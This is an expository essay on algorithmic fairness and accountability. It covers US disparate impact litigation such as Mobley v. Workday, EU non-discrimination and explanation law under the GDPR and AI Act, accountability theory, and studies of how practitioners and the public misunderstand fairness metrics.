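Title VII is still in force. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that workers can still bring disparate impact cases themselves. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. An employer that stopped checking its selection rates because federal agencies no longer pursued disparate impact cases could still lose a private lawsuit.

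The best-known private case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him on all three grounds. He says the tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026). In 2024 the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, which rests on a separate law that the Justice Department's opinion expressly does not address.

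In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims about disability discrimination and California employment law, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply, and the judge called this "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings decide who can sue and under which laws, but do not establish that the software discriminates.

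### Whether anyone can automate EU discrimination law

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The EU's equality directives don't specify how large the disadvantage has to be.

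European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how much disadvantage is too much, and what evidence is enough. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that the law deliberately provides no fixed test that a programmer could build into a system, and conclude that automating non-discrimination in Europe may be impossible.

Until 1999, employees in Britain generally needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice considered figures for 1985, when 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. The ratio of these rates, 0.89, would pass a four-fifths test. The Court thought the gap did not look large enough on its face to require justification, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. It left the decision to the British courts. The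 House of Lords found that the gap, which had lasted for years, was large enough, but upheld the rule because the government had a good reason for it.

The right comparison isn't always obvious from the data. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters more than six metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them. The woman who complained ran a shop there and was not Roma. The EU Court of Justice held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because the measure disadvantaged her too. An auditor who sorted customers by their own ethnicity would have put her in the wrong group.

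Wachter and colleagues still see a use for statistics, because algorithms make discrimination harder for people to notice. A shopper may see a guard follow only black customers, but a jobseeker can't see which advertisements other people received. Without statistics from the company, she may have no evidence to take to court. They therefore propose that companies routinely publish a measure called conditional demographic disparity, and that judges decide what it means.

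The measure compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, first overall and then among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a company for two kinds of job.

| | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Total | 90 of 500 (18%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

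Overall, women are 59% of the rejected applicants and 30% of the accepted ones. Within each kind of job there is no disparity, because women are 80% of both the rejected and the accepted office applicants, and 20% of both among warehouse applicants. The comparison within each job seems fairer to the company if women freely chose to apply for the more competitive jobs, but it conceals discrimination if the company's advertisements steered them away from the warehouse. The formula works for both comparisons, so a judge has to decide which one is relevant.

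Lawyers could also learn from being asked for a formula. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that both fairness metrics and the European Court's reasoning often rest on unstated moral assumptions. A judge who had to explain why 0.89 was acceptable in one case but not in another would have to state some of those assumptions.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 keeps this division of labour. It classes hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but it sets no acceptable ratio. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The equality directives apply in the meantime. The Act also allows developers of high-risk systems to process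 sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias.

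## Whether accountability requires understanding the model

Only some kinds of accountability require understanding the model. An employer can lose a disparate impact case even if nobody there knows how its hiring model ranks applicants, so the common claim that a model nobody understands leaves nobody accountable is too broad.

### What people mean by accountability

Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes several uses of the word:

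- Record-keeping. The system keeps faithful records of what it did, so that someone can review them later. Computer scientists often use the word this way.
- Answerability. Someone has to explain their conduct to an overseer, who can examine the evidence and impose consequences.
- Responsibility. Someone bears the outcome because they caused it, because they were at fault or because they had a duty.
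- Fidelity to norms. The system respects wider values, such as equality. In politics, "accountability" can mean almost any feature of good government.

A person can have a duty without being accountable for it. A judge has a duty to instruct the jury, for instance, but Kroll would call her accountable for it only if she also has to answer to someone, such as a higher court.

The political scientist Mark Bovens treats answerability as the core of accountability, which he defined as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. The actor might be a bank's head of lending, and the forum a regulator, a court or a journalist. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw four questions from his definition: who is accountable,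 for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar definition to AI itself and complains that too often we can't question a system, discuss its answers with it or punish it. We can now question a chatbot and discuss its answers with it to some extent, though what it writes about its own conduct may be false. Punishing it makes less sense, and in *No One to Blame* (2026) an AI strategy adviser doubts the point of punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate. Kroll avoids the problem by separating the software, which people keep records about, from the person or organisation that has to answer for it.

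Liability is different again. It is a debt to someone who has suffered harm, and a company can pay it without explaining anything.

### The Ariane 5 failure

The European Space Agency lost its first Ariane 5 rocket on June 4, 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, the software crashed because a number was too large for the format meant to store it. The backup computer failed first, and the main one, which was running the same calculation, failed almost immediately afterwards. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real change of course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered away, the forces on it tore off its boosters, and it self-destructed, as designed.

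The faulty routine helped balance the rocket on the ground and had no purpose after liftoff. Engineers had left it running in case of a short delay. They had also reused the code from Ariane 4, where they had left out protection against this kind of error to save computing resources.

The records were good enough for the investigators to trace the cause clearly. Responsibility was harder to assign. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could all have exposed the problem, but each group had concentrated on its own part of the project. The inquiry spread responsibility among them, and no person or team bore it directly. The agency was still liable for the loss of about $370 million, and would have been liable for any injuries caused by the debris.

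People understood this failure far better than anyone understands a large neural network, yet no individual answered for it. Kroll doesn't regard that as a complete failure of accountability, because the agency could blame its whole development organisation and because engineering practices changed. But he thinks clearer lines of responsibility before the launch would probably have led someone to demand more testing.

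### Four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. She revised the list for machine learning in a 2022 paper with Cooper and others.

| Barrier | In 1996 | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute to a program that it is hard to find who caused a harm | Developers also build on models and toolkits that other companies made for general use |
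| Bugs | Programmers treat errors as inevitable | Developers treat wrong predictions as a normal part of a statistical method |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the computer, which can't be morally at fault | People also blame mathematics or chance |
| Ownership without liability | Companies own their software but disclaim liability for it | Companies also refuse audits by citing trade secrets, and blame users for accidents |

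Suppose a vendor sells a model that checks scans for tumours and is right 94% of the time. A hospital uses it on 1,000 scans, and it misreads 60. If one of those 60 patients complains, the vendor can reply that the model is performing as promised. If she doesn't accept that as a reason for her misdiagnosis, the vendor can call her case a bug. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can switch between these excuses. But people decided that 94% was good enough to sell and to use, and they can try to justify that decision without knowing why the model misread any particular scan.

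Developers can also use randomness as an excuse. In one study that Cooper and colleagues cite, changing only the order of the training examples made a tumour detector's performance vary surprisingly. A developer could blame the missed tumours on chance, but she could also have trained the model several times and compared the results. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of making a similar excuse when it defended COMPAS by pointing to the conflict between fairness criteria, although somebody still had to choose between them.

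These barriers can weaken. As debugging tools improve, errors that programmers once called inevitable start to look careless. Many researchers developed methods to reduce discrimination by models rather than dismiss it as an unavoidable result of biased data.

### Narrower meanings in technical research

Researchers who want to build accountability into software need something they can compute, so they tend to focus on one part of the concept. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, defines accountability as establishing the responsibility of the people who interact with a system, such as a model's owner or a user who tries to steal the model.

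Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define "accountability attribution" as tracing a model's behaviour to the stages of its training. They measure how much the behaviour would have changed without a particular stage:

effect of a stage = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′)

Here θ stands for the finished model's internal numbers, and θ′ for the numbers it would have had if its developers had skipped the stage. γ measures how well the model does on an input x. In the experiments, γ depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a positive effect means that the stage helped.

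Finding θ′ directly requires training the model again without the stage. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the effect from how each training step changed the model and how later steps carried that change forward. In tests on three-stage models, the correlation between their estimates and the results of actual retraining ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces, and from 0.86 to 0.98 for one that detected toxic comments. The possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training after a stage, so early stages are the hardest to assess.

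Suppose one company trains a general model, a second adapts it to loan records, and a bank adjusts it for its own customers. If the method traces a bias against older applicants to the second stage, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish who chose the loan records, whether anyone had warned them, or whether the bank should have tested the model before using it. The method measures causal responsibility, not fault, duty or answerability. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as definitive evidence of individual fault, since one stage can reflect many earlier choices about data and labelling, but the word "accountability" in its name makes that mistake easier to make.

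Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, start from Bovens's definition but treat the model as the actor and its written reasons as the account. They trained three models on examples that justified breaking social norms, and the models' written reasons shifted from safety towards self-interest. This is a sensible way to study what training data does to a model's writing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may not reflect what the model computed, but argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not processes it can't observe. But real forums do more than judge explanations. A court also compares a witness's story with other evidence, and can punish her for lying.

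### The case for records and review

Kroll argues that people can govern a system without fully understanding it, as they already do with bureaucracies. Officials give reasons at a useful level of detail, and others review their work. An overseer can also judge particular cases even when nobody could have written a satisfactory rule beforehand. This is especially useful for contested concepts such as fairness, because people who can't agree on a definition may still agree on who should hear complaints.

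A bank's records could include the applicant's data, the version of the model, the score, the cutoff, any change a loan officer made, and the tests the bank ran before it adopted the model. Kroll requires that the records match what happened, that they stay intact, and that the overseer and the public can verify both. A regulator might discover from these records that the bank had skipped its tests or ignored a series of complaints, and either would be enough to find fault with the bank.

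A lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth depends partly on facts that nobody can learn by inspecting the algorithm involved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the ongoing case, which the families of deceased patients brought in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Establishing what managers knew about the errors, and how often reviewers departed from the tool, requires emails, logs and witnesses.

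Even complete understanding of a program may not be enough for accountability. Anyone who reads the code of a simple lottery program can see that it picks a winner at random, but a dishonest operator could run it a million times and announce the result that suits him. To trust the result, the public needs evidence that the operator ran the program only once, on the right list of entries. Kroll uses this example to argue that transparency can help achieve accountability but can't replace it. Transparency can also do harm, for instance if a military base publishes its guards' procedures and intruders use them to choose the day when the guards are weakest.

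Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that a duty to be transparent has little effect unless someone can hold an organisation accountable for breaking it. Johnson, an ethicist, thinks public debate has focused on algorithms and their opacity because people understand accountability too narrowly.

This shows that review can work without a full understanding of the model, but not that it usually does. Kroll himself says that records achieve little if nobody reads or acts on them, and that it is still an open research question how to use such tools in a way that demonstrably supports accountability.

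### When fault depends on the cause

Other researchers see opacity as a more serious obstacle. *No One to Blame* treats it as one source of unaccountability, because it stops people from finding out how a system produced a decision. Cooper and colleagues think transparency is necessary but not sufficient for identifying who is responsible for a harm.

Suppose the tumour model misses 30 tumours in a month at one hospital. The vendor may have trained it only on scans from older machines and not warned anyone, or hospital staff may have changed a scanner setting against the vendor's instructions. The list of missed tumours could be identical either way, but the vendor would be at fault in the first case and the hospital in the second. To decide who is at fault, someone has to find out why the model failed.

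Investigators may not have to understand the model's inner workings, however. They could run it on scans from old and new machines, taken with each setting, and see when the errors appear. Kroll accepts that it is important to understand the causes of a system's behaviour when possible, and he calls causal responsibility a key component of accountability. One of his examples is the pneumonia model, where doctors disputed the rating of asthma patients.

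*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility through the human intentions behind each layer of a system's design and use. This works for deliberate choices, such as predicting patients' costs instead of their needs. It is less helpful with the pneumonia model, since nobody intended it to treat asthma as protective.

The comparison with bureaucracies is also imperfect, because a court can ask a loan officer why she refused someone but can't cross-examine a scoring model in the same way. It can still ask the bank's managers why they relied on a model whose decisions they couldn't explain. If they have no good answer, the model's opacity is part of the case against them.

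On this reasoning, accountability depends on the role people give the model. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that someone must be able to explain high-risk decisions, but that opaque systems can support those decisions as long as people do more than check the outputs. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* similarly applies the demand for an explanation to the result rather than to the process that produced it. Babic and Cohen warn against meeting that demand with post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". They would rather people choose openly between an interpretable model and a possibly more accurate one.

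### Who is to blame and who must pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (ICML 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse: who is to blame when an AI system causes harm, and who has to compensate the victim. It argues that the answers require different information and that neither follows from the other.

Blame usually requires more. Nissenbaum adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two good answers they may have, a justification, which shows that the conduct wasn't faulty, and an excuse, which admits the fault but shows that blame would be unfair. A hospital manager might justify using the tumour model by showing that doctors working alone missed more tumours. Or she might admit that the scanner had the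 wrong setting, but offer the excuse that the vendor's manual had recommended it. She has to answer in either case, but deserves blame only if her answer fails.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, breaks blame into four factors. Participants considered whether the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI had:

- contributed to the harm
- done so intentionally
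- had an obligation to prevent it
- been able to prevent it with reasonable effort.

All four factors concern the parties' conduct, but the last can also depend on how the model failed. The company could have prevented the harm if a routine test would have exposed the problem, but perhaps not if the failure came from a rare combination of inputs that nobody had reason to try.

Compensation can require much less understanding of the model. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show that anyone behaved badly. A patient would have to show that the model missed her tumour and that the delay made her worse off, but not why the model missed it. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent them. This gives a vendor that is held liable a reason to investigate its own model.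 If missed tumours cost it $1 million a year in compensation, it could spend almost that much on preventing them and still save money.

Who is to blame for a harm and who must pay compensation can have different answers. If an engineer hid bad test results, she is to blame, but her employer may have to pay. A vendor that took every reasonable precaution may owe compensation even though nobody is to blame. So a patient who wants to know whether someone was careless may not find out from the settlement.

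### The right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them, whether or not they can show that anyone was at fault. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers disagreed about what that phrase meant.

The GDPR requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this covers how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. One argument for their reading is that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a specific decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the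 right to contest a decision. Williams and colleagues found an industry definition of transparency that seemed to follow Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this question in a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), the contract would have cost €10 a month, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

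Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused her anything. But the Court had held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must let the person understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court therefore required more than a general description of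 the system, but didn't require the company to hand over its algorithm.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right in Article 86. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system.

| | GDPR, after the ruling | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those with such effects that rely on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system |
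| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the AI system |
| To whom | The person the decision is about | A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What | The procedure and principles applied to her data | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

It was uncertain whether anyone could use Article 86 in late 2026. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, the AI Omnibus, had postponed parts of it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed parts are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover how to classify high-risk systems and what their providers and users must do. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, these sections now apply from December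 2, 2027.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. But the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply yet. A bank could argue that it doesn't have to explain its decisions until December 2027. A customer refused credit could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring as high-risk and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the right. A court may have to decide.

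### Whether technical explanations satisfy the law

A printout of a model's weights would not satisfy the ruling, because few customers could use it to understand or challenge a refusal. A list of feature attributions comes closer, since it identifies which data influenced the decision. But people often misread such lists and can't reliably use them to predict what would happen if an input changed.

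Counterfactual explanations fit the ruling better. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of $9,000. This explanation would not be enough if she suspected age discrimination.

Article 86 also requires information that no analysis of the model can provide and that has to come from the bank's procedures and records. To explain the system's role, the bank has to say whether a loan officer reviewed the score of 0.35, what else she considered and whether she had the authority to overrule it. If officers approve almost nobody with a score above 0.2, an honest explanation would mention that too.

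An explanation must also be true, and the customer can rarely check this. One issue in the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) was verifying the accuracy of the information. A customer who is turned down for poor credit despite a good score has an obvious reason to doubt the company's explanation. An authority that can see the data and rerun the assessment could determine whether the explanation is true, which makes the authority the kind of forum that Bovens described.

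Individual rights also do little for people who never use them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that when governments use machine learning to make decisions, both counterfactual explanations and transparency create problematic dependence among citizens, officials and AI experts. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise how officials use their power. If a welfare agency sent every refused claimant an accurate account of her own case, claimants might learn which facts had counted against them, but not why the agency had chosen to count those facts.

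## What the misunderstandings cost and what reduces them

Citizens can't scrutinise a rule they don't understand, and few people outside machine learning would know what a company meant if it said its hiring software satisfied demographic parity. The 2018 tutorial gave examples of such misunderstandings, but examples can't show how common the misunderstandings are. Researchers have since tested people's comprehension, interviewed staff who work with colleagues from other fields, and tried a few remedies.

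### Whether people understand fairness rules

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave members of the public a fairness rule in plain English and asked nine questions about it. The first survey had 147 participants and applied demographic parity to hiring, employee awards and the judging of a student art project. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to match their share of the applicants. One question was whether this rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified people. It does not, because if half the applicants are women and the four best candidates for four jobs are men, two of the offers still have to go to women.

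People got 6.2 of the nine questions right on average. Those who disliked the rule did better than those who liked it.

| Opinion of the rule | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with it | 7.0 |
| Agreed with it | 5.5 |
| Gave no opinion | 5.1 |
| Said they didn't understand it | 4.4 |

In a second survey, Saha and colleagues gave each of 349 people one of four fairness rules. They dropped some questions that measured comprehension poorly, and people averaged 53% on the rest. Participants with a degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. The hardest rule was equal false negative rates, which requires the manager to turn down the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Several people couldn't see why the manager would turn down anyone qualified. The comparison between rules is rough, though, because only four questions remained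 for that rule, compared with seven for demographic parity.

Again, people who understood a rule less objected to it less, which worried Saha and colleagues because serious problems could go unchallenged. However, the correlation was only 0.11, so comprehension accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much people liked the rule. The surveys also can't show that teaching people a rule would make them object to it.

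Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. In the second survey, confidence had no relationship with scores. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relationship among 35 human resources staff and 35 jobseekers who used FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching system treats different groups. People who were already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but they scored little or no better on a test. The human resources staff did no better than the jobseekers.

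Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group the system treated worst. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female". People who spent longer on the tasks did better. Understanding the measures made no detectable difference, probably because the dashboard displays the worst-off groups prominently. Staff could therefore use such a tool to spot a disparity, but a company shouldn't assume that they can also choose between fairness criteria.

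Researchers who study these confusions make similar mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues warn that people may wrongly take a high "impact ratio" as a sign of fairness, but they define the ratio as a group's rate divided by the most privileged group's rate, so a high ratio does mean nearly equal treatment. Saha and colleagues use "predictive parity" for comparisons of error rates, although other researchers use it for equal positive predictive values, a criterion that conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, treat demographic parity and statistical parity as the same thing in their introduction, then describe them as two criteria that are hard to satisfy together.

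### What goes wrong at work

Holstein and colleagues conducted interviews and surveyed 267 people for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), an early study of practitioners. Boufaied and colleagues summarise it as finding that researchers concentrated on ways to correct models, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting better data and checking for bias when they had little demographic information.

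Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Many began by confusing fairness with accuracy, and one said it was the first time he had heard of fairness. People who confuse the two can miss serious failures. Suppose a face recognition system is right about 931 of 950 light-skinned users and 30 of 50 dark-skinned ones. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but it is wrong about two in five dark-skinned users. One interviewee described a similar problem in Ecuador, where a model built with American data kept making mistakes about black people.

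Companies often depend on individuals to translate between fields. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers and product managers. Some explained fairness to colleagues, adapted abstract guidelines to particular products and reconciled different ways of measuring fairness. One engineer wrote teaching materials in their spare time. Employers often didn't notice this work, and most fairness software was designed for a technical person working alone.

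Having a specialist fairness team doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2022 interviews with 11 people who built recommendation systems at seven large technology companies. The interviewees struggled with the fairness teams' vocabulary and sometimes received advice about designs they had already replaced. The fairness teams had to ask what the engineers' abbreviations meant, and they often joined only once a system was in online testing, when changes were harder to make.

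The same engineers had little trouble working with lawyers. One said that a refusal from the legal team was "a clear 'no'", and the engineers knew the reason for it. Lawyers also joined projects earlier. Their questions may have been easier too, since whether a company may collect certain data has a more definite answer than whether its recommendations are fair. Still, the contrast suggests that people can work well with another profession without sharing its vocabulary if they get a clear decision early enough.

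For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for discrimination, and found some of the clearest cases of wasted work. Lenders often have one team build a model and another test it. They keep race data from the builders because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer said that after a bad result, the testers would tell the builders to change the model but not what was wrong with it, so the teams went back and forth while the builders guessed. Another engineer said they left a job partly because of this separation.

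A shared vocabulary wouldn't fix this, because the builders need information the lender won't give them. One institution lets them run a tool that estimates bias, but only a limited number of times. Otherwise someone could run it 150 times and work out the demographic information from the results.

Lenders also meant different things by testing for disparate impact. Many compared outcomes between groups, but one compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If 10% of one group and 20% of another had defaulted, and the model predicted the same rates, that lender would consider the model low risk. A lender that compared outcomes might investigate the same model because the second group got far fewer loans.

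Some arguments between modellers and fair lending staff were about money. A vendor described modellers who would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49 on a measure of predictive performance because the original scored 0.50. That is a loss of 2%, and the vendor pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The modellers understood what their colleagues wanted but didn't think it was worth the cost.

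### Explanations nobody can use

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether software developers could explain a model to people outside their field. The 194 participants were graduate students, most of whom had some experience in data science or software engineering. They had to explain a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, to the nurses who would use it and to their patients.

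Most of the developers produced explanations that only another developer could follow. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the eye scan as a list of numbers. Others highlighted parts of the scan without saying what the highlighting meant. A few did much better, including one who told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could cause blindness, and that they should urgently see an eye specialist.

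The researchers judged the explanations themselves rather than showing them to nurses and patients. They had interviewed medical staff and patients beforehand, but they may have been stricter than real users would be. The students also had no clinicians to consult, whereas a company making such a device probably would.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) found that legal experts also had trouble understanding technical explanations. They showed the experts several explanations of a refused loan, including SHAP attributions and counterfactual explanations. The experts thought the explanations lacked information. They tended to judge GDPR compliance by whether an explanation would help the applicant exercise her rights, and the researchers couldn't conclude that any of the methods complied. Only nine people completed the questionnaire and six gave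 interviews, so the study offers informed opinions but can't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

State and colleagues also counted software downloads. By February 2024, people had downloaded the SHAP package 193 million times and DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations, 1.5 million times. Downloads don't measure the number of users, but developers seem to encounter attributions far more often than counterfactual explanations, the kind that best fits the European court's later ruling.

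### Why loose usage persists

Using precise language takes time, and employers seldom reward it. The people Yan and colleagues interviewed all spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and half had trouble reusing their coworkers' fairness measures because nobody had documented them properly. Vague requirements can also be convenient. Black and colleagues found that uncertainty about what regulators wanted could help a lender justify doing the minimum, although it gave some fair lending teams room to do more.

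Researchers have an incentive to choose impressive names, because plainer ones would make their papers sound less important. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in 2018 about "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meaning implies more than the researcher has shown. If someone calls a formula "disparate impact" instead of "ratio of selection rates", readers may assume that it is the legal test without its inventor having to argue that it is.

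Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that nobody has to answer for social claims, their term for statements in research papers about a method's practical abilities or benefits to society. Reviewers check whether a method outperforms others on a standard dataset, but usually don't ask for evidence that it would help anyone. The people it might affect rarely get to question the researchers, so the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability is missing. Later papers then repeat the claim and cite the earlier papers, even if the benefit never appeared.

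Kou and colleagues consider three excuses. Researchers may say that justifying social claims isn't their job, but Kou and colleagues reply that researchers needn't become social scientists to offer some evidence. Researchers could instead delete the claims, but funders and readers would still assume that the work was useful. Finally, researchers may say that nobody can trace a harm to a sentence in a paper. Kou and colleagues agree that this is currently hard, but don't think it justifies doing nothing.

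That difficulty weakens their case more than they allow. They contrast papers that praised face recognition with the false arrest of Robert Williams, which followed a face recognition error. The arrest shows that the technology can fail badly, but not that the police relied on anything in those papers. The argument is more convincing as a complaint about evidence. A paper that claims to make loan decisions understandable should test whether applicants understand them, even if the claim has hurt no one.

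### Written policies and checklists

Nahar and colleagues also tested a remedy. In their first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy on explanations, some a sentence long and others with detailed requirements. Which version they received made little difference. Students often claimed to have complied when they obviously hadn't, so a manager who relied on their self-assessments would have been falsely reassured.

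In the second experiment, the other 70 students all got the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance with most requirements rose, but 86% of the explanations for patients still required knowledge of machine learning, down from 88%. Only four of the 70 students met the required reading level. More students discussed how people would use the device and what could go wrong when the policy was enforced. However, the second group took the course in a different semester and knew from the start that they were writing for nurses and patients, so enforcement wasn't the only difference between the groups.

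Kou and colleagues similarly criticise the ethics checklists and impact statements that conferences ask researchers to complete as shallow and loosely enforced. One engineer told Yan and colleagues that checklists helped with thinking through a decision and gave "more confidence" in it. More confidence is a benefit only if the decision also improves, which the interviews couldn't test.

### Glossaries, questions and teaching

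Boufaied and colleagues want project teams to agree on definitions of fairness early, and Yan and colleagues recommend better documentation of fairness measures. Neither study tested its proposal. A glossary could plausibly prevent people from using "predictive parity" for two conflicting criteria, but they would still have to decide which criterion to adopt.

Experience in lending suggests official guidance can at least make practice more consistent. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on estimating borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, many lenders took it as permission to test for discrimination that way. Guidance can also spread mistakes, as fairness toolkits did with the four-fifths rule.

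Inspection seems to matter more than wording. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at lenders covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance, and they cited regular examinations by regulators as the main motive for their work. These are insiders' accounts, and the study did not compare lenders with and without inspections. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its lending rules, so researchers may be able to see how much of the work continues without that pressure.

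Structured questions have a mixed record. Mulligan and colleagues tried their list of questions about fairness only on a past dispute. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, which checks whether an explanation can answer a user's question, reduced misreadings in a test. Kou and colleagues have so far only proposed a catalogue of social claims with the evidence each kind needs, and diagrams that link a paper's claims to its evidence.

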